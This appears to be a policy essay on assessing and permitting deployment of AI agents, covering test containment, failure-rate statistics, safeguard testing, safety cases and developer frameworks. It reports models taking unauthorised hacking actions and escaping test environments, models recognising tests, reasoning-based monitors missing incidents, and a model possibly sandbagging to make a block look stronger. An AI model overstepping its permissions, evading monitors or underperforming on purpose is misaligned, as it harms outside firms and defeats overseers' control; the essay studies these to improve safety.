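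The causes of the incidents suggest what safe testing requires.

| What went wrong | What testers should do |
|---|---|
| The instructions ruled out internet access, but the connection was open | Block outside connections by default, and check from inside the test environment that the block works |
| Agents had open access so that they could download tools | Supply copies of the tools, or allow only named sites and record why |
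| The instructions did not say which systems were off limits | Name the permitted targets and forbid everything else |
| The task seemed impossible, or the agent had no way to abandon it | Confirm that the intended solution works, and give the agent a way to stop |
| Nobody was watching | Monitor each run live, with the power to halt it |
| Later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left online | Keep runs from leaving anything that other runs can reach |

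The block on outside connections matters most. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected". Clear instructions help, but a tester can't rely on a model to follow them while testing whether it will.

Monitors also need to judge an agent by its actions. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify what happened as not real. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught such behaviour.

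A developer can't pass these responsibilities to a contractor, just as Buick couldn't leave the inspection of its wheels to the firm that made them. Partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they can run its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. Anthropic also learned how hard it is to find out afterwards what happened. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it describes how a review of old test transcripts found the first three cases, and urges other developers to carry out similar reviews. That first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a relevant set, and a later one covered 481 million.

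Tighter containment can make a test less realistic. AISI allowed internet access because human attackers have it, and a model without it might look less dangerous than it is. Testers can recover much of the realism with simulated websites and copies of real software. If they still want a live connection, they should be able to explain what they would learn from it and how that could change a decision. AISI now requires a specific justification each time, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer AISI's standard practice.

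### Testing what the model can do

Capability tests measure what a model can do at its best. A low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough, so the Code requires "elicitation", which means bringing out a model's full abilities. Testers can give the model better tools, more computing time, carefully written prompts and further training. They must get at least as much out of the model as criminals plausibly could, and test it with at least the tools that customers are likely to give it.

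Samwald and colleagues also say the testing team needs the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing budget to repeat its tests, and engineers to check whether software bugs or refusals have lowered the scores. They regard at least 20 working days as appropriate for most tests, so a launch schedule that leaves only a week would need strong justification.

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should test the model with the changes outsiders could make, since they can remove its safeguards. To assess the risk from dangerous knowledge, it can run what the Code calls a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. This measures the risk more directly than an exam score does, because a model that can answer textbook questions about a hazardous process may add little to what people can find with a search engine.

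The Code allows a shortcut when a new model resembles one that the developer has already found safe. The new model must score no higher on suitable benchmarks, raise no materially different scenarios, and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The word "known" weakens the last condition, because a developer that hasn't tested a model's tendencies knows of no differences in them, and benchmark scores reveal little about tendencies. In Anthropic's simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, a difference that a test of hacking skill could not have revealed.

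### Measuring how often the agent misbehaves

Suppose the invented agent completes *n* realistic test sessions without damaging any outside system. If its true failure rate is *p* and the sessions are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is approximately

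*p* = 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table applies this to the agent's ten million sessions a year, at $200,000 per incident.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Incidents a year at that rate | Losses at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | $2 billion |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | $200 million |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | $20 million |
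| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 | $2 million |

An agent can complete 3,000 trials without a failure and still cause 10,000 harmful events a year. Passing these trials also does little to distinguish a safer agent from a more dangerous one. An agent that fails once in 100,000 sessions has a 97% chance of passing all 3,000 trials, and an agent that fails ten times as often still has a 74% chance.

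The true rate may be far lower than the upper bound. The developer may have other evidence for a lower figure, such as a long record with a nearly identical agent. If it relies on that record, it should say so and defend the comparison between the two agents.

Even 300,000 trials may not be enough. An agent that fails once in 100,000 sessions would fail about three times in 300,000 trials on average, and would have only a 5% chance of no failures. The bound rises to about 4.7/*n* after one failure and 6.3/*n* after two. Under a disproportion factor of 3, the developer may omit human review only if *p* is below one in 60,000. If the true rate is one in 100,000, showing this with 95% confidence would typically take about 1.2 million trials, with about 12 failures among them. At $5 a trial, that costs $6 million, compared with $10 million for a year of human review. A developer may well find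 it more sensible to pay for human review than for the trials needed to justify omitting it.

If the developer repairs a fault and then resumes testing, it should restart its count of clean trials, at least for every kind of task that the repair could affect. The repair has changed the agent, and may have taught it to handle that one test without changing its underlying tendency.

The 3/*n* rule holds only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose 5% of real sessions involve a task the agent can't finish within its permissions. If it damages an outside system in one in 5,000 of those sessions and one in a million of the others, it will cause about 110 incidents a year. A team that tested only ordinary tasks would expect about ten. Anthropic's tests had a gap of this kind, because they had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted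 solution. A developer can test difficult situations separately, and 15,000 trials without a failure would be enough to set an upper bound of one in 5,000 on the failure rate in those situations.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 trials consist of 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, and the agent's fault appears only in particular situations, the developer has sampled only 30 situations. The fault could still appear in nearly 10% of all situations. AISI's runs weren't fully independent either, since later agents used what an earlier one had left online.

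Finally, testers have to notice the failures. If a monitor catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Testers can check a monitor by giving it recordings of known failures and counting how many it flags.

Small samples can miss even a common fault. AISI ran the challenge 43 times with Mythos 5, which took unauthorised actions in nine of those runs. At that rate, a tester who ran it three times would have had about an even chance of seeing no unauthorised actions.

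### Why one score is not enough

A model can have a high average score and still be unreliable. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people generally find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, 16 correct answers in total, their average score fell to 86%.

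If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers right in a row only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed every time, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. In one group of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one, while the other three caused few failures. A safety assessment therefore needs to repeat each test to find intermittent faults, and vary its details to find cases that a model consistently gets wrong.

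Scores also depend on the model's settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 achieved the 16 correct answers 68% of the time when it reasoned at length, but only 35% of the time with little reasoning. A developer that tests its agent on the most expensive setting but sells it on a cheaper one has not tested the agent as customers will use it.

These percentages don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. The test included only questions that some model had already got wrong, and miscounting mugs is less serious than damaging a server. Individual people working without tools got about 91% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models did. The results are still a reason not to treat a single score as evidence of reliability, because the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grew from 7 percentage points on one try to 29 when the test required consistency.

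### Testing the safeguards

The more a developer's decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the Code requires the developer to test it, including against people trying to defeat it. The developer also has to consider whether the safeguard will become less effective over time.

It is often much easier to measure how well a safeguard works than how often an agent fails, because testers can stage as many dangerous sessions as they need. Human review, for example, is supposed to stop half of the incidents that get past the access list. To check this, the developer could slip 200 staged incidents into the reviewers' queue. If the reviewers caught 100, the developer would know the catch rate to within about seven percentage points. This test would take a few hundred sessions, whereas measuring *p* might take a million.

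The 3/*n* rule doesn't work against attackers. If testers try 50 ways of getting round the access list and all of them fail, the rule gives an upper bound of about 6% on the success rate of similar attempts. But an attacker searches for an attempt that works, rather than picking at random, and can then use it repeatedly or publish it. Developers can learn more by giving skilled people time and a reward for breaking the safeguard, and recording how long they take.

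Developers should also test safeguards together, in case they miss the same incidents. Anthropic checked several of its safeguards against the three incidents it had studied most closely. The filters in its public Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, and those in its coding product would have blocked two. This evidence is useful but limited, because a filter that catches only 37% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching all three.

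### Can tests show that a model is safe?

Häggström thinks the tests developers now rely on are fundamentally inadequate. No finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. If a model is able and inclined to deceive its testers, they can't trust the test results, and using those results to show that it isn't deceiving them would be circular. Testing also requires the developer to run the model before knowing whether that is safe. The incidents of July 2026 confirmed this last point a year after he made it.

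Models can often distinguish tests from real use, and may behave differently as a result. AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. But it warned that the models might have behaved well because they recognised the test, and that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

Tests can be useful without proving a model safe. A developer can put an upper bound on how often ordinary failures happen without trying every situation, just as an opinion poll doesn't have to question every voter. Bad results are also informative even when good ones are suspect. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise testers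 to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model describes the setting as a simulation in its reasoning.

The developer can also reduce the circularity by relying on safeguards that work whatever the model intends, such as a network block. It can test the block by telling the agent to try to get past it. A model could secretly hold back and make the block seem stronger than it is, so the block should also withstand attacks by human experts who know how it works.

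This reply works for the invented agent, whose failures are limited and frequent enough to count, but not for a model that might get around every safeguard. Nobody can run three million trials to show that the chance of a global catastrophe is below one in a million, and even one failure would be too many. Häggström is right that tests that find no failures don't meet the burden of proof for such risks. The developer needs another reason to think the model is safe, such as good evidence that it lacks the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe.

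### Estimating exposure and severity

The Code requires an estimate of the probability and severity of each risk, which can be a number, a range or a verbal rating such as "moderate". The evidence may support only a verbal rating, but a range is more useful to anyone who has to act on the estimate, because two people can agree that a risk is moderate while one expects ten incidents and the other a thousand.

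Exposure depends on how much people use the agent and what it can access. If the evidence supports a failure rate between one in 300,000 sessions and one in 50,000, and customers might run 5 million to 20 million sessions a year, the developer should expect between 17 and 400 incidents a year. Reporting only the central figure of 100 would hide the possibility of $80 million in losses.

An average can also hide the worst cases. The agent's incidents cost $200,000 on average, but perhaps 99 in 100 cost $50,000 and the other costs about $15 million. Someone who had seen only ten incidents would probably have seen none of the expensive ones, and would then put the average at $50,000, a quarter of the true figure. Testing won't correct this, because an incident's cost depends on who owns the damaged system and what relies on it. The developer has to get that information from the firms, from insurers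 or from records of past computer failures.

If the agent damages software that thousands of firms use, one mistake could harm many of them at once and cause more harm than a year of separate mistakes. The developer should estimate that scenario separately instead of including it in the average.

### Independent review

The Code also requires outside evaluators, who have no stake in the launch date, to test the model. This doesn't apply if the model qualifies for the shortcut, or if the developer has made a serious effort to find qualified evaluators and failed. A developer that can't find any must count the missing review as an extra source of uncertainty. The evaluators must be independent of the developer, financially and otherwise, and they need the same kind of access, time and information as the developer's own team.

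This is routine in other industries. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe how aviation software must meet documentation standards that let public authorities audit it at every stage. They argue that this has helped the industry innovate, because companies know better where they stand if something goes wrong.

Review can improve an assessment before the reviewers report anything. Anthropic agreed to let the evaluation group METR investigate its incidents, with access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees who could share confidential information. While collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found the set that its first search had missed, which contained the fourth incident.

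Outside evaluators can make mistakes too. A partner firm built the tests involved in Anthropic's four incidents, and AISI, which evaluates other organisations' models, also had an incident. So a developer should check an evaluator's containment before giving it a model without safeguards. A good reviewer should also question the assumptions behind the developer's tests. Repeating the developer's 3,000 trials would confirm its figures, but asking why none of them involved a task without a permitted solution would have been more valuable.

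### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Under the Code, a developer must set its criteria for acceptable risk in its safety framework and apply them to each risk and to the overall risk. The criteria are normally tiers based on what a model can do, and may also include the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached.

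The developer also has to leave a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that people might bypass. Suppose it decides that the invented agent may fail at most once in 100,000 sessions. It thinks its monitor catches 80% of failures and that real use might provoke failures twice as often as the tests do. The tests then have to support a rate of one in 250,000, which requires 750,000 trials without a failure instead of 300,000.

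If the risks are acceptable, the developer may proceed. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then identify, analyse and judge the risks again. A new safeguard can bring new risks, as scaffold fans do, so the developer can't just subtract its expected benefit from the old risk estimate.

The main weakness of this procedure is that developers write their own criteria. They have to justify these criteria to the EU's AI Office, but Samwald and colleagues give no number comparable to HSE's limits on the risk of death. Two developers could follow every step, reach the same estimate and make opposite decisions. A developer can make its decision easier to defend by setting the criteria before it sees the results, and by asking whether the people at risk would have reason to reject those criteria.

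### Recording the evidence

In its report to the AI Office, the developer must explain why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are, and what foreseeable circumstances would invalidate that justification. It must describe how each relevant test worked and include all results that bear on the risks, along with any available reports by outside evaluators. The developer must keep the detailed record of its tests and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. It will later use the same evidence to support the safety case for deployment.

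For each relevant test, the report must also include at least five samples of what the model received and produced, chosen at random so that the developer can't pick flattering ones. Five samples will usually miss rare failures, since a fault that occurs in 1% of runs would appear in them only about 5% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it should do so for any agent that could harm outsiders.

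Records need to include reasons as well as results. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance. They recommend that AI developers document their trade-offs and the reasons for them. If the developer of the invented agent omits human review, its record should give the estimate of *p*, the disproportion factor, the evidence for each, and any objections from staff. Otherwise nobody can later tell whether the decision was reasonable at the time.

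Developers also publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's earlier cards had reported milder forms of the faults behind its four incidents, such as Claude Mythos Preview recklessly searching for users' login details. Under the Code, a developer that identifies such a propensity would then consider what the model might do in other circumstances, such as a hard task with an open internet connection, and build a scenario and a test from the answer. Anthropic added such a test only after the incidents, and acknowledges that its earlier checks gave no warning of faults this severe. Readers of a system card should therefore look at what the developer did about a problem as well as whether it disclosed it.

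### Changes that require a new assessment

An assessment applies to a particular model in a particular setting, based on the evidence available at the time. The Code requires a developer to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined the report's justification. This could happen because further training, new tools or more computing power have changed what the model does, or because customers are using it in new ways. It could also happen after a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one at another company, or when better tests show that the old ones were inaccurate. Even without such a reason, the developer must normally provide an update at least every six months for its most capable models.

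If the developer itself is making the change, it must complete the new assessment before releasing the changed model, but it doesn't have to repeat work that is still valid. A new typeface in the invented agent's menus needs no tests. If the agent can now send email, however, the developer has to return to the list of hazards, because the agent's clean record without email is weak evidence of how it will behave with email.

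It is best to write the triggers down as numbers before release. For the invented agent, they might be more than 15 million sessions a year, any session longer than eight hours, any new kind of access to outside systems, or a second confirmed incident in any month. A developer that waits until after launch to decide which changes matter will have a financial incentive to call a change minor, because the agent will already be earning money.

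## Deciding whether a model may be deployed

An assessment gives a developer estimates and a record, but someone still has to decide whether the developer may release the model. Suppose the invented agent has completed 30,000 realistic trials without damaging an outside system, and the limit is one damaged system per 100,000 sessions. From these trials, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below one in 10,000. This evidence doesn't show whether the agent meets the limit, so the decision depends on whether the developer must prove that it does or others must prove that it doesn't.

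### Three forms of permission

The freedom to deploy a model could work like the freedom to ride a bicycle, drive a car or sell a new medicine. Anyone may ride a bicycle on the road if they take care not to hit people. A car's owner may drive it only while it is roadworthy, but nobody approves each journey. A drug company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it.

| Arrangement | Starting point | Burden of proof | What follows from a breach |
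|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom with duties of care | The developer may deploy | Anyone who objects must show that the developer was careless | The developer has wronged the people it endangered and must correct the fault, but it may go on deploying with care |
| Conditional permission | The developer may deploy only while it meets stated conditions | The developer must be able to show that it meets them | The freedom lapses, and the developer must stop until it meets the conditions |
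| Ban with licences | Nobody may deploy | The applicant must satisfy an authority beforehand | Deploying without a licence is wrong even if the model is safe, and breaking a licence's terms can end it |

If developers are free to deploy and owe only a duty of care, this developer may release the agent unless an objector shows that the developer has been careless. Outsiders will find that hard because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. Under a conditional permission, the developer must first either complete another 270,000 clean trials, which would cost $1.35 million at $5 each, or find other evidence. Under licensing, it must also wait for the authority's decision. In Hohfeld's terms, the authority has the power to create the developer's privilege to deploy.

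Putting the burden of proof on the developer will sometimes delay a safe agent. An agent that fails once in a million sessions is ten times safer than the limit requires, yet it has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 trials. The developer would then need more trials, which take time and money. This delay is usually less harmful than putting the burden on objectors, because an unsafe agent may then damage hundreds of systems before anyone can prove it is unsafe.

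The best rule depends largely on whether anyone could repair the harm. A duty of care with compensation can work when losses are limited, the developer can pay and victims can find out who injured them. Victims of AI agents often can't find this out, so a conditional permission seems better even for the invented agent. For a model that might cause a global catastrophe, licensing has a large advantage because an outsider checks the evidence before release, and a penalty afterwards would be useless. But a licensing authority without enough expertise could delay useful models or approve dangerous ones, and its paperwork might favour established companies over newcomers.

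Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, would also shift the burden of proof after an incident. A developer that keeps its training and operating practices to itself would have to show that its model did not cause a reported harm. If it registered them with a public authority, it would instead face assessment against a recognised standard. This is sensible because the developer has the logs and the firm reporting the harm usually doesn't. But applying the rule to every reported harm would invite false reports. It would be fairer to ask the reporting firm for some evidence first, such as a record of traffic from the developer's servers when the damage occurred.

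### Assessed or not, harmful or not

Suppose a developer assesses an agent properly, adopts the required safeguards and releases it, and nobody is hurt. The developer was free to release the agent, and the only remaining question is whether the developer keeps meeting the conditions.

Now suppose that the release was just as careful but did some harm. An agent that runs ten million sessions a year and fails once in a million will damage about ten systems a year, and has only about a one in 22,000 chance of damaging none. If harm alone made a release wrong, nobody could rightly release an agent on this scale. The developer may owe the firms affected compensation, but that doesn't show that it should have withheld the agent.

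The opposite case is an untested model that harms nobody. Suppose ten developers each have a model with a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and all ten release without testing. On average, nine of the models will do no harm. But all ten developers had the same evidence at release, so no rule they could have followed would have permitted only the nine harmless releases. If permission depended on results, each developer would learn only afterwards whether it had been allowed to deploy. If permission is conditional on testing, none of the ten was allowed to deploy. The nine whose models did no harm have nobody to compensate, but they must stop deployment and do the tests.

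If an untested model causes harm, the developer was wrong to release it and must answer for the damage. The developer may reply that testing would have made no difference. Sometimes this will be true, since the test in the earlier example missed one flaw in five. The reply is a fair answer to the charge that skipping the test caused the loss. It is much less convincing if permission to deploy depended on testing, because the developer then caused the damage by releasing a model it wasn't permitted to release.

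A developer that tests a model, finds a serious flaw and releases it anyway is more to blame than one that never tested, because it knows what it is exposing people to. A developer can also test properly and still be misled. An agent whose failure rate is just above the limit has nearly a 5% chance of passing 300,000 trials. If release were permitted only when the true failure rate was below the limit, no developer would ever know whether it had permission. The conditions should therefore be ones a developer can tell it has met, such as having the required evidence and safeguards.

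### Showing that the conditions are met

A developer can show that it meets the conditions by writing a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer must explain why its test results support that conclusion, so the results alone are not a safety case.

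For the invented agent with its access list, the central part of the argument might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Without the access list, the agent would damage an outside system in at most one in 20,000 sessions | 60,000 clean trials | The trials left out tasks that the agent can't finish within its permissions |
| The access list prevents at least 80% of those incidents | Staged incidents, and attempts by skilled people to get round the list | Someone finds a reliable way round it |
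| Customers will use the agent much as the testers did | Records from a small early release | Customers connect it to a new kind of system |

The first two claims combine to give

1/20,000 × 0.2 = 1/100,000

which is the limit. The developer needs only 60,000 clean trials instead of 300,000, because it relies on the access list for the rest. If the list prevents only 60% of incidents, the rate doubles to one in 50,000 and the argument fails. Each figure also has a margin of error, so a prudent developer would leave some slack. A critic who reads the case can see which claim to attack, which is hard to do with a statement that the developer has tested the agent extensively.

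OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the kinds of claim such an argument can use. A developer might address the risk of malicious users by arguing that the model reliably refuses harmful requests, that monitors would catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. It might address the risk that the model itself has bad goals by arguing that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, that its values or its obedience can be relied on, that overseers would stop it, or that the system gives it no means of doing the damage. Claims about the system, such as that its network access is blocked, are generally easier to check than claims about the model's values.

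Safety cases are standard in some older industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to consider using them to judge whether AI companies comply with future regulation. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI still describes full safety cases as an aspiration. It doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

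People who write a safety case naturally look for reasons to believe it. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines counter this by requiring a colleague who did not help write the case to produce a dissenting report on its flaws, to which the training team must respond. Each senior reviewer, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can veto the training run, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Developers could sensibly use the same procedure for deployment, although it has the obvious weakness that everyone with a veto works for the company.

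### What the leading developers have promised

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve of them. Nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

These promises concern very large harms. OpenAI's framework covers only events that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The invented agent's $20 million a year is far below that. A developer that satisfies its own framework may therefore still breach its duties to the firms its agent will damage.

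The three best-known frameworks work differently. The table uses Anthropic's version 3.4 of July 2026, OpenAI's version 2 of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0 of September 2025, all of which Singhal cites as current in November 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts extra precautions | Abilities such as helping to make biological weapons or automating AI research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment |
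| What deployment depends on | A judgement that the benefits justify the risks, plus some fixed protections | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Precautions suited to the level reached; otherwise deployment halts |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal safety and compliance councils |

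When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind's councils review and approve the company's response, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). METR quotes the relevant parts of the company's framework.

OpenAI's framework is the clearest example of a conditional permission. A model with High ability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with Critical ability needs them during development too. But how strict this condition is depends on how "sufficiently" is interpreted. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that the sections on safeguards don't state any level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A team that is 70% sure a safeguard works and one that is 99% sure could both call it sufficient.

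In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, it found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might already have Critical ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and had put its largest planned run on hold. It also said it needed a broader approach than the existing framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and set out safeguards for releasing it.

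The pause shows that the framework had some effect on what the company did. However, OpenAI wrote the detailed conditions for this level while it was preparing to release the first model that had reached it, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the conditions constrained the release or were written to fit it.

Anthropic has moved away from making deployment conditional on adequate protections. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a list of what it plans to do whatever others do and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says it cannot commit to following the industry list on its own. Anthropic now publishes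 a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks.

The change upset some people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an author who takes significant responsibility for the change says Anthropic always kept the right to revise the policy, but admits that people could easily have got the impression of a binding promise to pause. A commenter on the essay recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi says the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

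A company that openly reserves the right to change a policy doesn't breach Ross's duty to keep promises merely by changing it. But if its staff told people the policy was binding, and those people took jobs or gave support because of that, they have a complaint that the company's reserved right doesn't fully answer. Anthropic's new policy is more candid about what the company will do, but it gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

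### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic and OpenAI both make some precautions depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

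Anthropic's clauses mostly do the opposite, adding promises when competitors' conduct allows it. They apply to models that can automate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its main competitors can make such an argument, it promises to delay until it can too. If only one competitor has a much better safeguard, and Anthropic could copy it at similar cost, it promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

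Anthropic may also go ahead despite high risk across the industry, partly on the ground that its own models add little to that risk. In that case it must explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must then approve the report.

A competitor's carelessness may make a filter against misuse less useful, but it doesn't make an access list or a network block against accidents any less useful. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will choose the most helpful model available, so if a rival's model is just as capable as OpenAI's and refuses nothing, strict filters on OpenAI's model may prevent few attacks. But if a rival's agent accidentally damages 1,000 firms' systems a year, the invented agent still damages another 100.

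Even for misuse, OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer sets a low standard. Suppose three companies' filters stop 99%, 95% and 50% of dangerous requests. The first company could let its rate fall to 51% and still meet the requirement, because it would be more protective than the third. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and the company assesses that risk itself.

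### If someone worse would deploy anyway

A developer may argue that if it holds back, a less careful company will take its place. Anthropic gives a version of this argument for its new policy, saying that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

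The argument depends on how the two agents' incident rates compare and how many sessions would otherwise go to the rival, but people rarely state these numbers. Suppose the invented agent would damage 100 systems in its ten million sessions, and a rival's agent would damage 300 in the same number. If 80% of those sessions would otherwise go to the rival, releasing the invented agent avoids 240 incidents and causes 100, a net reduction of 140. If only 20% would go to the rival and the rest wouldn't happen, it avoids 60 and causes 100, a net increase of 40. With a rival three times as dangerous, release reduces incidents only if more than a third of the sessions would otherwise have gone to the rival.

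Even when the argument works, it doesn't justify a careless release. With the access list, the invented agent causes 20 incidents instead of 100, which raises the net reduction in the favourable case from 140 to 220. The list might drive customers to the rival, but the developer would have to lose about 29% of its sessions that way before the list did more harm than good.

The argument is weaker for catastrophic risks. Suppose a company releases a model with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe when a rival is about to release one with the same chance. If the risks are independent, the company's release nearly doubles the chance of a catastrophe unless it keeps the rival's model off the market.

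The argument also faces a moral objection. Each outside firm has a claim against a developer that damages its system, whatever anyone else would have done, just as a burglar can't defend himself by saying that a rougher burglar was on his way. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the developer may have a justification that the burglar lacks. If releasing the agent lowers the risk to every outside firm, the developer can justify the release to each of them, and most would presumably prefer it. The argument is much harder to accept when a release protects some outsiders by endangering others.

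When companies reason this way, two developers that would both rather wait may both release because each expects the other to. Anthropic recognises this as a collective action problem, and its promise to match careful competitors is a sensible partial answer because it gives those competitors a reason to be careful first. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for AI companies to act together, with governments changing their incentives and helping to monitor them, so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. A company that says it can't be the only one to wait should work hard for an agreement to act together, and should say publicly on what terms it would stop.

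The developer should also carry the burden of proof here, since it profits if people believe the argument. OpenAI's clause is better than most uses of the argument in one respect, because it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system. Developers can far more easily predict that somebody will release one.

### Developers as judges of their own models

Singhal objects to safety frameworks mainly because the developer chooses which risks to consider, sets the thresholds, and judges whether its own precautions are good enough. Singhal starts from an international standard that defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk. Under that standard, society's values determine what is tolerable, whereas under a safety framework the company does.

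Singhal concludes that the frameworks provide security rather than safety. A gun locked in a cabinet that only its owner can open is secure, but people are safe only if the owner and everyone else with a gun refrain from shooting them. Similarly, a developer can keep its model within the boundaries the developer has set while customers, connected software and other models together cause harm outside them. The "conscience fallacy" is the belief that a system is safe because its developer has trained the model to have good judgement. Singhal accepts that safeguards on the model are necessary and leaves open how well they work.

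Developers have most of the expertise needed to assess a model. They know how they trained it and hold the test results, and a regulator would have to learn much of this from them. This is a good reason for developers to carry out the assessment, but not much of a reason for them to decide how much risk other people should bear. An engineer may know better than anyone how often a bridge will fail without knowing what failure rate the people who cross it ought to accept. HSE's limits on the risk of death are useful partly because the companies that create the risk didn't set them.

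Expertise also has limits where a company has a reason to be optimistic. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. Few people were better placed to estimate what the model could do than those at OpenAI, but according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated it.

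Outsiders can't easily check whether a company is following its own procedures either. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the public has to trust a company's judgement, it should at least be able to find out who at the company assesses the risks.

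Anthropic largely agrees with the objection in principle. It says the best way to apply its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make safety arguments and which arguments are adequate. For now, it requires external review only when a report both covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements. But Anthropic's leaders can go ahead even if the reviewers think its argument is bad.

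The fairest division of labour is for developers to estimate the risk, independent experts to check the estimate, and a public body to set the limit. If no public body has set a limit, a developer should at least publish its own well before it has a model to release.

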